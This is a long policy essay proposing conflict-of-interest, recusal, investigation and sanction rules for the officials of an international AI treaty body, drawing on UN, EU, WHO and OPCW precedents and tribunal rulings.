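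Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. The chemical weapons organisation argued that the tribunal had no power to review the decision because its head was not a staff member and the decision was political. The tribunal rejected both arguments in July 2003. It held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political, and that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation at will. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani never had.

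The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him his salary up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for moral injury and planned to give it to the organisation's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, which his successor had already held for almost a year.

The ruling was right but a weak deterrent, because the United States got a new director-general within months and the organisation paid the compensation. The head of an AI treaty body would know this before ordering an inspection of an American or Chinese developer. A ban on government instructions does little to protect her independence if a powerful government can have her dismissed for ignoring them.

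An AI treaty should therefore allow the council to remove a director-general only for incapacity or grave misconduct, and only after the independent hearing. The council could suspend her on full pay in the meantime, since she would otherwise keep her emergency power over thresholds. Under the ISIA draft, a director-general who wanted a second term would have a reason to please the council members who would vote on it. A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason, at the risk of keeping a mediocre director-general for longer.

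For example, the treaty could read, "No official except a representative of a Party shall seek or receive instructions from any government, political party or developer. No Party shall seek to influence such an official or punish one for a decision. Such an official shall take no part in a case if a government with a stake in the outcome employs, pays or has lent that official. Nationality alone shall bar an official only from signing the final report. The Director-General shall serve a single term, and the Council may remove the Director-General only for incapacity or grave misconduct that an independent panel has found after a hearing."

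## Declarations, checks and recusal

The bans and waiting periods in an AI treaty would do little if nobody knew which ties each official had. Officials therefore have to declare their ties, and an ethics office has to check the declarations and keep officials off cases that their remaining ties affect. Existing organisations are good at collecting declarations but much worse at checking them.

### From application to recusal

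Suppose an engineer applies for a job preparing violation cases. She owns Nvidia shares, left OpenAI three years ago and has a brother who works at Google DeepMind.

A candidate should file her declaration with her application. If she filed it after getting an offer, the managers who had picked her would want every tie to look harmless. But the UN's ethics office reviews people "under consideration for, or newly appointed to" senior posts, according to the United Nations' *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026), so some of its reviews come after the appointment.

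An ethics officer who does not report to the director-general then compares the declaration with public records, such as company filings and the engineer's publications, and asks her about anything unclear. The officer can clear her, with or without conditions, or reject her. The officer should report to the council on each candidate for director-general before it votes.

Any conditions go into a written plan with an entry for each tie. The engineer must sell her Nvidia shares before she sees confidential information. Her old job needs no action, because she has no stake left in OpenAI and the two-year limit on judging a former employer has passed. She must stay off Google's cases for as long as her brother works there, and a colleague named in the plan will take them. She signs the plan before she starts. Her manager gets a copy of the restrictions but not her financial details.

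Once in the job, an official confirms her declaration every year and reports any change within seven days, or within three days if a developer approaches her about work. Annual forms alone leave long gaps. UN staff, for example, file each March for the previous calendar year, so shares bought in January 2025 would not have to appear until March 2026. The ethics office also spot-checks some officials, who must support their declarations with documents.

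When a case opens, the ethics office should search its own register for officials with ties to the developer, because emailing everyone to ask who has ties to Google, for example, would reveal the inquiry. An official who steps aside should lose access to the file, stay out of meetings about it and have no say in who replaces her. If she runs the unit handling the case, the case should go to another unit, because her deputy would still depend on her for promotion.

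### What officials must declare

The best existing model for declarations is the form for candidates to the EU's scientific panel on AI, in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Candidates list five years of jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research support, including support that went to their institution. They also list patents, expert testimony they have given for others, and any interests of their spouse, children or parents that could seem to undermine their independence.

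The financial question is too weak for a treaty body. Candidates need to report a current investment only if it is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5 per cent of a company's votes, so €9,000 of Nvidia shares could go unreported. Some candidates might also think the tick-boxes for "shares" and "other stock" don't cover options, loans or stakes in venture funds.

| Subject | What a treaty body's officials should declare |
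|---|---|
| Money | Every share, option, fund, loan or royalty linked to a developer, whatever its value, and any promise to give such assets away |
| Work | Paid and unpaid roles over five years, rights to return to a job, and promises not to criticise an employer |
| Job prospects | Applications, approaches and offers |
| Research | Grants, computing credits and joint papers, including support for the official's department |
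| Politics | Government pay, work on policy towards developers, and party or campaign posts |
| Property | Land and power projects that serve data centres |
| Family | All the financial interests of a spouse or dependent child, and any jobs or large stakes that other close relatives are known to have |

The form has to cover more than money. Of the 201 potential conflicts that the UN's disclosure programme identified in 2025, 70 concerned finances, 92 outside activities and 35 family or personal relationships.

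The form should also tell officials, as the Commission's guidance does, that declaring an interest is not an admission of wrongdoing. People who expect to lose the job if they answer honestly have a reason to leave an interest out.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for its 40-member panel to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and to keep doing so throughout their service. The resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures or what happens if a reviewer finds a conflict, and it does not require the disclosures to be published.

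Later UN statements have not filled these gaps. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technologies office had independently reviewed the candidates, but he did not mention conflicts of interest. The UN's FAQ does not say who reviews the disclosures.

The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The list of members at the front gives their countries but not their employers. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions.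 Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. The UN does not appear to have published the declarations since. When Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, there was no public review of his interests to settle the matter.

The resolution also allows no more than two members with the same affiliation. This stops one company from dominating the panel, but not the industry as a whole, since twenty companies with two seats each could fill it. The limit did not affect the members from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, because each works for a different firm. Yet Guterres described all the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution" when he announced the list in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

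As Tony Oweke explains for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed rules, so the panel's chairs and vice-chairs have to write its procedures themselves. Member states set the conflict-of-interest policies for the equivalent panels on climate and biodiversity. Letting experts write their own rules may be tolerable when they summarise research, but it would be a bad arrangement when they advise on violation findings.

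### The EU's scientific panel on AI

The EU panel is closer to what an AI treaty body would need, because its 60 experts help enforce a law. They advise the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and they can formally warn the office that a model poses a risk across the EU.

Article 68 of the Act requires the experts to be independent of any AI provider (roughly, any company that develops AI systems and puts them on the market). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts, during their two-year term, from being employed by a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The call for candidates applied the same restrictions from the date of application.

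The test does not cover shares or past jobs, which the Commission considers when it reviews the declarations. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until October 2024, could therefore join the panel. The test covers an expert's own contracts but does not mention her employer's. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for leading developers. Nothing suggests that either man broke the rules, and an ethics office should be able to handle both kinds of tie by keeping people off particular cases.

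The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and a record of influential research. The Commission had to appoint between one and three people from each EU country, and from each of three close partners, including Norway, wherever it could find suitable candidates. Citizens of these countries had to fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission put other good candidates on a reserve list so it can quickly replace a member who develops a conflict.

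The AI Office could check candidates' declarations against public information, such as their publications. If it found a conflict, the Commission could reject the candidate or appoint her with restrictions, which might keep her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The European Commission has published the members' biographies and declarations in a single document. Under the terms of the call, it also takes steps to keep the forms out of search results, though a journalist or a rival company can still find them.

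This system has two weaknesses that a treaty body should avoid. The AI Office reviews the experts whose advice it uses, so it has a reason to be lenient with someone it badly needs. The Commission also says it keeps candidates' data only for the panel's term of office, so the declarations might be gone if a developer sued over a decision three years later. A treaty body should keep declarations for at least ten years after an official leaves.

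Some critics wanted a stricter approach from the start. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group, argued that the Commission could not manage conflicts of interest and had to eliminate them. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join a separate advisory forum instead. ICCL is right that conflicts from current jobs should be eliminated. But no rule can make an official's brother give up his job, and excluding everyone whose department once took a developer's grant would deprive the treaty body of many of the best academics.

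Declarations also need rechecking when the panel takes up a particular subject. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. A member's old tie to one of the companies involved might not matter for most of the panel's work but create a conflict of interest at that meeting.

### How the UN's checks perform

The UN's financial disclosure programme is much larger than either AI panel's system. It covers senior staff, people who handle purchasing or investments, and the ethics office's own employees. An outside contractor reviews the forms.

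| UN financial disclosure programme, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| People who had to file | 5,492 |
| People who filed | 5,485 |
| People whose forms the UN checked against documents | About 275 |
| People with a potential conflict of interest | 166 |
| Recommendations for dealing with conflicts | 237 |

About 3 per cent of the people who had to file had a potential conflict. The rate was similar at the UN's refugee agency, where 19 of 819 filers had a total of 23 potential conflicts (UNHCR, 2026). A treaty body should expect a higher rate because it would recruit so many of its experts from one industry.

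These figures include only the conflicts reviewers identified, mostly from what people chose to declare. In its report, the UN does not say how often its document checks found something a filer had left out, so outsiders cannot tell whether 3 per cent is close to the true rate.

The UN checks only about 5 per cent of filers' declarations against documents each year. If it picks filers at random, someone who hides a shareholding for a four-year term has an 81 per cent chance of never being checked. Checking a quarter of officials each year would cut that to 32 per cent. With 275 checks a year, a treaty body could probably cover everyone who works on thresholds, inspections or violation findings.

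The type of check matters as much as the number of checks. UN filers must supply outside documents for every item they declare, which shows whether those items are accurate but can easily miss an account the filer never mentioned. An AI treaty body has a better source because it regulates the developers and could require them to submit yearly lists of their staff, contractors, grant recipients and private shareholders. It could then search those lists for its officials' names. Sending the officials' names to the developers instead would be less intrusive for the developers' employees, but it would reveal to the developers who the inspectors were. Most publicly traded shares would not appear on such lists, so officials should authorise their banks and brokers to send statements directly to the ethics office.

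Even honest declarations do little good if nobody follows them up. About 70 UN filers had not finished the process by the end of 2025, some perhaps because they had not answered questions or carried out a recommendation. The UN ordinarily refers them to the head of their office. A treaty body should instead block such officials' access to case files until they finish the process.

### Secret advisers in the 2009 pandemic

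Secrecy about its advisers hurt the World Health Organization in 2009. That June it declared an influenza pandemic on the advice of an emergency committee whose members' names it kept secret. The declaration was worth a lot of money to vaccine makers because it triggered supply contracts that some governments had signed in advance.

A year later, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that scientists who helped write earlier WHO advice on stockpiling influenza drugs had done paid work for the drugs' manufacturers. The scientists had mentioned this work in other publications, but WHO had not published their interests alongside the advice. WHO said it had kept the names of the emergency committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure. It released the names in August 2010, after declaring the pandemic over, and the list showed that several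 members had ties to drug or vaccine companies.

In 2011 an independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy, which had made people suspect that WHO had something to hide. The pandemic had turned out milder than many people feared, so they asked who had profited from the alarm. An AI treaty body that shut down a developer on secret advice would face the same question from the developer's government, even if the advice was sound.

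### What to publish

Other scientific bodies fall between full publication and secrecy. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The panel adopted its policy in 2011, after a review by the world's science academies found that it needed one. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. A scientist who holds a view she believes is correct, and gains nothing personally from it, does not have a conflict.

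Confidential review of declarations may work for the climate panel because its authors assess published research that anyone can read. Much of an AI treaty body's evidence would be secret, so outsiders would have to rely mostly on what they knew about the people who assessed it. Publishing the declarations also lets journalists and rival governments catch omissions that the ethics office missed. It protects officials too, since nobody can blackmail them over a tie that is already public.

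But a detailed list of inspectors' debts, home towns and children's employers would also be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Declarations can also expose relatives, who have not chosen public life. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations online. It held that publishing named information about an official's partner or relatives went too far, partly because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

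The UN's experience suggests that most senior officials will accept some publicity. Each year the UN invites its top officials to publish a summary of their interests. The United Nations' *Public Disclosure* lists Guterres among the participants for 2025, when 129 of 146 eligible officials took part, the highest rate since the scheme began in 2007. Fourteen declined, citing security, privacy, or cultural or personal reasons, and three did not reply. Because the scheme is voluntary, readers cannot tell which of these officials were in danger and which had something to hide. Publication should therefore be compulsory, with exemptions that the ethics officer grants case by case.

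When the director-general, a council delegate, a head of division or an outside expert has a tie to an AI developer, the treaty body should publish the developer's name, the type of tie, its approximate value and what the official has done about it. It should keep addresses, account numbers, party membership and relatives' names confidential. For a family tie, an entry such as "a close relative works at Google" gives the public enough detail.

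Inspectors need more protection, so their names should stay off the public register unless they receive a waiver. Under the ISIA draft, two states must approve an inspection team, and the ethics office could instead show those states a summary of the inspectors' ties.

Publishing an adviser's conflict of interest cannot replace recusal, because council members may still give the adviser's advice too much weight, as participants did in the experiments by Cain and colleagues.

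### Recusal on a fifteen-seat council

A few recusals could leave a council unable to vote. Article III of the ISIA draft sets a quorum of two-thirds, so ten of the fifteen members must attend. The draft does not specify whether recused members count towards the quorum, and the table assumes they do not.

| Members recused | Members left | Quorum? | Votes needed for a majority of all members | Votes needed for a majority of those voting |
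|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | Yes | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 5 | 10 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | 9 | No | No vote possible | No vote possible |

With five members recused, the council can still act, but only if all ten remaining members attend. Any one of them could block a violation finding by staying away. A sixth recusal would block it even if every other member wanted to vote.

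If five of the 15 members are recused, a finding needs eight of the ten remaining votes if the treaty requires a majority of all members, but only six if it requires a majority of those voting. The ISIA draft is unclear about which applies. It specifies "members present and voting" for changes to thresholds, but only "a majority" for inspections and most other decisions, so a developer's lawyers could argue that those decisions need eight votes however many members step aside. Removing the director-general takes a two-thirds majority. If that means two-thirds of all members, all ten remaining members would have to vote for her removal after five recusals.

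Requiring a majority of all members also defeats the purpose of recusal. A delegate whose husband works for the developer helps the developer as much by stepping aside as by voting against the finding, because either way the finding has one fewer vote. The EU panel has the same problem. It needs a majority of all 60 experts to issue a formal warning about a model, so if ten stepped aside, 31 of the other 50 would have to agree.

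Five delegates would rarely have personal ties to the same developer, particularly if the treaty forbade them to own shares. But the number not voting could rise quickly if states that had invested in the developer chose to abstain as well.

The best solution is for each state to name two alternates in advance. The ethics office would review their declarations at the same time as the delegate's, so a replacement could step in within hours. At least one alternate should come from a different ministry than the delegate, and neither should report to the delegate. This keeps the council at fifteen and prevents a government from avoiding an awkward vote by sending a delegate with a conflict. However, alternates do not resolve the conflict created by a state's own stake in the developer.

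A lower quorum is a useful fallback if a state has no alternate ready, but it needs a limit. If six members stepped aside and the quorum fell to two-thirds of the other nine, six members could meet and four of them could declare a violation for the whole council. The treaty should therefore require at least six votes in favour of any decision, which is a majority of the ten members needed for the smallest meeting the ISIA draft allows. If fewer than six members are free to vote, the case should go to the conference of all member states.

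For example, the treaty could say, "Every official shall declare all ties to developers before appointment and within seven days of any change. The Ethics Officer shall check and publish the declarations, omitting details that would endanger someone or identify a relative. An official shall take no part in a case that a remaining tie affects. A Party whose representative steps aside shall send an alternate whom the Ethics Officer has already cleared. If no alternate is available, the Council shall calculate its quorum and majority from the members entitled to vote, but every decision shall require at least six votes in favour."

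## Investigating breaches and applying sanctions

An official who hides shares in an AI developer and then votes on that developer's case may not have committed a crime in any country. US criminal law on conflicts of interest, for example, covers federal employees but not international officials. Even where the conduct is a crime, immunity may prevent prosecution. The treaty body therefore has to investigate breaches and punish officials itself.

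### What national courts can do

Functional immunity protects international officials from national courts for what they say and do in their official role. It continues after they leave office, because otherwise a government could wait for an inspector to retire and then prosecute her for an unwelcome report. UN staff have this protection under a 1946 convention, and many other organisations have similar rules.

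The immunity does not cover private acts. In one case, a staff member refused to return money that the UN's credit union had sent her by mistake. According to a United Nations summary, the tribunal that heard her case considered itself bound by a Zambian court's decision in the credit union's claim against her. Bribery is harder to classify, because taking the money is a private act but the vote it buys is an official one. The evidence may also be in files that national police cannot open without the organisation's consent.

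Under the 1946 convention, the UN secretary-general must waive an official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. The Security Council can waive the secretary-general's own immunity. Governments decide whether to waive their delegates' immunity, and delegates have no immunity in their own country's courts.

The host state can prosecute crimes that an official commits outside official duties, ask for the official's immunity to be waived or, in serious cases, make the official leave. The official's own state can often prosecute its nationals for crimes abroad, but staff usually have functional immunity there too. That state may also be reluctant to convict someone who was helping its own developer.

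Other states can sometimes act instead. Vitaly Vanshelboim, a Ukrainian, was deputy head of UNOPS, a UN agency in Copenhagen that manages projects. Spanish police arrested him in March 2025 on a warrant from New York, where he is accused of taking at least $2 million in bribes from a British businessman, according to Reuters' *Spanish court orders ex-UN official extradited to US in bribery case* (2025). A Spanish court ruled on 21 October that he could be extradited, according to Zagaris (2025), *Spain Finds Former Director of UNOPS Extraditable to the U.S. for Corruption*. The ruling could still be appealed and needed the Spanish government's approval, according to Devex's *Former UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge*. The arrest came more than two years after the UN dismissed him, so a treaty body could not rely on national courts to protect a pending case.

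An AI treaty should require the director-general to waive an official's immunity on charges of bribery or trading on secret information, unless a panel of outside judges finds that the charge is a pretext. The council should decide whether to waive the director-general's own immunity, subject to the same review by the panel.

### From complaint to appeal

In March 2023 a local security assistant for the UN in north-eastern Nigeria signed a letter as executive director of a small charity, asking the army to let it operate there. Dealing with the army was part of his UN job. He said he had signed for a friend who was away arranging a burial, but the charity's registration gave the assistant's private email address. The judge in *Okoh v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2025) did not believe him and upheld his removal. The table shows how long each step of the case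 took, with time limits that would suit an AI treaty body.

| Step | Time since the complaint in Okoh | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to investigators | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| Suspension | 6 weeks | 3 days, from the affected files |
| Notice to the official | 9 weeks | As soon as investigators have copied the records |
| Final investigation report | 8 months | 3 months |
| Formal charge | Nearly 12 months | 4 months |
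| Sanction | 13 months | 6 months |
| Tribunal's judgment | 32 months | 12 months |

Anyone, including a developer or a rival state, should be able to report a breach. Reports should go to an investigator, not the ethics officer, who may have approved the tie being reported. Roscher (2021), in *Review of the ethics function in the United Nations system*, found that a few ethics offices still did investigative work and said they should stop.

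Investigators first check whether the report identifies a specific tie that would break a rule. If it does, the official loses access to the affected files but keeps her pay. This is a precaution, so it needs much less evidence than a sanction. Investigators should copy her records before telling her about the allegation. They should then interview her, with a lawyer present if she wants one, and let her comment on a draft of their report. The Nigerian assistant had no lawyer at his interview and got ten days to comment.

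Three judges from outside the treaty body should then hold a hearing. At the UN, managers decide on a sanction before the official can challenge it in the tribunal. By then a wrongly dismissed inspector has lost her post, and her organisation may be allowed to pay her instead of taking her back. At the treaty body, the judges should decide the facts and recommend a sanction, which the director-general could reduce but not increase. The official could appeal to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which heard José Bustani's case.

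Resigning should not end a case, because the official may still have money to repay. But former officials also have a right to be heard. In 2025 the International Monetary Fund's tribunal ruled for a retiree whom the Fund had barred from its premises without properly considering his side, according to Peter Hansen Law's *“YY”, IMFAT Judgment 2025-5 (Merits)* (2025).

### Who investigates the director-general

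This procedure does not work when the suspect is the director-general, who would normally appoint the investigator, control the investigator's budget and decide the sanction. The UN's independent watchdog has asked whether UN bodies had any way to review allegations against their highest officials (Joint Inspection Unit, 2006). Its *Review of mechanisms and policies addressing conflict of interest* (Sukayri, 2017) examined conflict-of-interest rules more broadly. Its *Review of the state of the investigation function* (Roscher, 2020) still described the handling of allegations against agency heads as unresolved.

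Roscher found that UN agencies had divided the work in very different ways.

| Who investigates | Example in 2020 | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal office | The UN Development Programme's audit director decided whether to open a case against the programme's head | Knows the organisation and can start at once | Works for the suspect |
| Outside inspector | The World Intellectual Property Organization used an outside investigator | Owes the suspect nothing | Needs time and security clearance |
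| Committee of states | The Universal Postal Union's council investigated, and could end the head's contract by a two-thirds vote | Has the power to act on what it finds | Delegates may be protecting their own developers |

Roscher recommended that an outside body investigate and that the member states' governing body decide how to respond to the findings. An AI treaty body should adopt this division but let the outside body open a case without asking the council. At the International Maritime Organization, the council decides whether to open a case. Under that rule, eight delegates at an AI treaty body could block an inquiry into a director-general who had favored their countries' developers.

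The conference of all member states should appoint the inspector for a single six-year term and set her budget. Roscher suggested terms of five to seven years for heads of oversight offices, preferably not renewable, and a ban on taking another job in the same organisation afterwards. The ethics officer needs the same protection, because she will hesitate to criticise a director-general who decides whether to renew her contract. In 2021 Roscher found that ten UN organisations limited neither the terms of their heads of ethics nor the jobs they could take afterwards. Five organisations split the term into several contracts. In many organisations, the annual ethics report reached member states as the agency head's own report.

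The World Intellectual Property Organization had no rules on how its member states should reach a conclusion after receiving an investigation report. An AI treaty should require the council to vote on the inspector's report within 60 days and publish its reasons. While the director-general is suspended, the council should exercise her emergency power over thresholds. If someone accuses the inspector, an oversight office from another organisation should investigate.

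### Proof and proportion in three rulings

The UN Dispute Tribunal's ruling on the Nigerian assistant depended on whether he was connected to the charity. Vanshelboim and a UN official in Guinea-Bissau admitted most of the facts, so the judges in their cases concentrated on how serious the breaches were.

Vanshelboim brought UNOPS a series of investments with companies connected to the British businessman, and the agency put about $62 million into them. The UN found that he and his family had received benefits worth at least $3.1 million from the same man, including an interest-free loan and a tennis sponsorship for his son, none of which he had disclosed. The UN dismissed him, fined him a year's salary and demanded $63.6 million. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), he challenged only the financial penalties, arguing that a committee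 had reviewed the deals and his boss had approved them. The judges replied that he supervised most of the committee's members, dominated its meetings and rushed its decisions. According to the United Nations summary, they put the loss at $58.8 million, which UNOPS would not have handed over if he had disclosed the conflict. *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025) records that his appeal went to the tribunal's full bench in October 2025.

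The head of the UN Development Programme's office in Guinea-Bissau steered a contract worth about $300,000 to a non-profit whose regional director was his close friend and former partner. He told the friend how much money the office had left, forwarded him colleagues' emails and helped improve his bid. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Egenhoff v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), the judge upheld the finding of misconduct but called dismissal excessive, because the official had made no money and had wanted a useful project to succeed. The judge ordered a written censure instead, with reinstatement or two years' pay. The United Nations' *UNDT/2024/108, Egenhoff* (2024) lists the judgment as under appeal.

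When officials could lose their jobs, the tribunal requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which means the facts must be highly probable. A balance of probabilities can be enough in other cases, as in the United Nations' *UNDT/2022/126, Nderitu* (2022), which also concerned an undisclosed interest. Neither standard requires proof that the tie changed a decision. The judges treated the payments to Vanshelboim as illegal even without proof of an explicit bargain, and in the Guinea-Bissau case it was enough that the official had put his agency's reputation at risk. An AI treaty body should not require such proof either, because it could almost never prove why an inspector wrote a lenient report.

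The rulings are less consistent on how severe sanctions should be. In 2025 the UN's appeals tribunal upheld the dismissal of a staff member who had misused her office to benefit the UN's athletic club, although she may have gained nothing herself. According to a UN summary, the tribunal held that any dishonesty that damages an employer's trust warrants dismissal. This is the better approach for an AI treaty body, because sanctions should reflect the possible harm as well as the gain. An inspector who warns a friend about a visit could do far more damage than one who makes $1,000 on undeclared shares, even if the first earns nothing.

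An order to repay money needs separate proof from a disciplinary sanction. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Elobaid v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025), the judge left the disciplinary sanction in place but cancelled an order to recover $86,000. An AI treaty body would struggle to value the harm from a biased threshold decision, so it should recover what the official gained, which is easier to calculate.

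### Sanctions for each kind of official

| Official | Who decides | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Director-general | Council, after the judges' hearing | Dismissal, loss of leaving payments, repayment of gains, permanent ban from office |
| Staff and inspectors | Director-general, within the judges' recommendation | Censure, demotion, fine, dismissal, repayment, ban on later posts |
| Staff on loan | Director-general, within the judges' recommendation | End of the loan, repayment, ban on later posts |
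| Council delegates | Their own government, at the council's request | Recall and replacement, repayment under national law |
| Outside experts | Council | Removal, loss of fees, a public notice |
| Contractors | Director-general | Cancellation, repayment of fees, ban on bidding |
| Former officials | The judges | End of cooling-off payments, repayment, ban on later posts |

The treaty body cannot dismiss a delegate. If the judges find a breach and her government refuses to recall her, the council should stop counting her vote until the government sends an alternate. The state then loses its vote by its own choice and can recover it within a day. The government accepted the duty to replace her when it joined the treaty, even if it now calls the suspension an attack on its sovereignty.

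Fines linked to salary are too small to deter officials, given the sums in AI. An official on $180,000 who made $3.1 million from a developer would still be $2.9 million ahead after a fine of a year's pay. Making her repay the gain would also leave her no worse off than if she had never broken the rule, apart from losing her job. If one hidden tie in four came to light, the treaty body would have to fine her three times the gain, on top of repayment, to remove the expected profit. Few officials could pay that, which is another reason to spend money on detection. The treaty should require states to enforce repayment orders in their own courts, because a dismissed official can ignore a demand from her former employer.

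### Decisions that a conflicted official took part in

Suppose the council finds a developer in violation by eight votes to seven. A journalist then reveals that one delegate in the majority owned shares in a competitor, and the developer demands that the finding be annulled.

Courts tend to be strict about decisions in which a judge with a conflict of interest took part. In 1998 Britain's highest court ruled by three votes to two that Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, had no immunity from arrest. It then set the ruling aside because Lord Hoffmann, one of the three, chaired a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case, although nobody had shown that he was actually biased. A new panel of seven judges again ruled against Pinochet, on narrower grounds. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a ruling can be invalid if a judge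 who should have stepped aside took part, even if his vote made no difference, because he may have influenced his colleagues.

Voiding every decision affected by a conflict of interest would be dangerous for an AI treaty body. The developer could restart a prohibited training run while the council decided the case again, and a dispute like PharmaMar's could last for years. A developer could also secretly give shares to a delegate's husband, then reveal the gift to void the decision if it lost. But if every such decision stood, a company could be punished on the vote of someone who profited from the result.

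The best rule is to vote again if the vote of an official with a conflict of interest could have changed the result. If she had stepped aside, her state would have sent an alternate, so the test is whether the result would have been different if the alternate had voted the other way.

| Votes for and against a finding | Members with a tie | Result if their alternates had voted the other way | Consequence |
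|---|---|---|---|
| 8–7 | One in favour | 7–8 | Vote again |
| 9–6 | One in favour | 8–7 | The finding stands |
| 9–6 | Two in favour | 7–8 | Vote again |
| 7–8 | One against | 8–7 | Vote again |

In the last row, the developer may have escaped an adverse vote because a delegate owned its shares. The developer would have little reason to complain, so any member state or the outside inspector should also be able to request a new vote.

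Vote counts don't show whether an official shaped a decision without voting, as Vanshelboim did. The council should therefore also vote again, whatever the original margin, if an official with a conflict of interest led the investigation, wrote the proposal or chaired the meeting. Someone without a conflict should check that official's work before the new vote. A minor role, such as checking a translation, should not be grounds for reopening the decision.

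Under this rule, the developer that lost by eight votes to seven would get a new vote but not an annulment. The delegate's alternate would vote within 14 days. Until then, inspectors could keep the developer's chips sealed, but the council could not destroy them or recommend a military strike. If the new vote overturned the finding, the developer would get its chips back with compensation. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, losing the use of 10,000 H100s for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million, which is small compared with the hardware's value of about $310 million.

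Anyone who wants a new vote because of an official's conflict of interest should have to request it within 30 days of learning about the conflict. A developer should have no right to a new vote if it created the conflict, or if it knew about the conflict and said nothing until it lost the first vote.

Emergency changes to thresholds need a different rule, because the director-general's role in them is always decisive. If she had a conflict of interest when she made the change, a looser limit should lapse at once, while a stricter one should stay in force until the council votes on it, which it should do within a week. Developers that trained larger models in good faith under the looser limit would not have broken the treaty, but the council should decide whether they may keep those models.

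An inspection cannot be undone, even if an official with a conflict of interest voted to order it. If inspectors found chips in a hidden server room, the chips are real regardless of who ordered the visit. The council should be able to use that evidence unless the official with the conflict had handled it.

### People who report breaches

Colleagues are often the only people who can see that an official is favouring a developer. *Article X* of the ISIA draft from If Anyone Builds It requires states to prevent retaliation against people who report treaty violations, cancel secrecy agreements that would silence them, and offer them asylum. It also requires the agency to keep a confidential channel that can take anonymous reports.

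These protections work better for an engineer who reveals a hidden data centre than for an analyst who reports her own director-general. The draft requires states, but not the agency, to prevent retaliation. It also has no conflict-of-interest rules, so an official's undeclared shares might not count as a violation that someone can safely report.

A dispute at the UN's pension fund shows why the employer needs to be bound too. In March 2020 a group of investment staff complained to the secretary-general about his representative in charge of the fund's investments, according to a judgment of the UN Dispute Tribunal (2025). The UN later removed one of the staff who had complained. According to XUNICEF News and Views (2025), a blog for former UNICEF staff, the tribunal found the removal unlawful and retaliatory, and the UN had withheld two internal reviews that the judges ordered it to produce.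 The judgment came about five years after the complaint.

The Joint Inspection Unit reviewed 28 UN organisations in 2018 and found some progress on whistleblower policies, but wanted all of them to do more to protect staff from retaliation (Raja, 2018, *Improvements needed to whistleblower policies in UN system*).

If an AI treaty body dismisses or demotes someone within two years of her reporting a breach, it should have to prove that it would have done so anyway. If it withholds documents, the tribunal should assume that they support her. Complaints of retaliation by the director-general should go to the outside inspector. At the UN, internal investigators can handle many retaliation complaints. In 2025 the UN's appeals tribunal upheld the referral of one complaint to them and dismissed the complainant's claims of bias as too vague (United Nations, 2025).

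Reporting a breach should not excuse the reporter's own misconduct. In *2025-UNAT-1567, Anastasia Rotheroe* (2025), the UN's appeals tribunal upheld findings of harassment and other misconduct against a staff member, regardless of whether she was a whistle-blower. Mistaken reports made in good faith should carry no penalty, but deliberately false ones should, since a rival state could use them to remove a good inspector.

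### Developers that offer jobs or shares

Punishing only officials would leave developers free to keep trying to influence them. The UN Convention against Corruption requires its parties to criminalize bribing an international official in connection with international business. But a developer can hint at a well-paid job without asking for anything in return, and a prosecutor would find it hard to treat that as bribery.

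The treaty should require states to forbid developers from offering serving officials any job, shares, computing credits or other benefit, whether or not the developer asks for a favour. The ban should cover offers to spouses and offers made through recruiters or investors. It should not stop a developer from employing an official's brother on ordinary terms.

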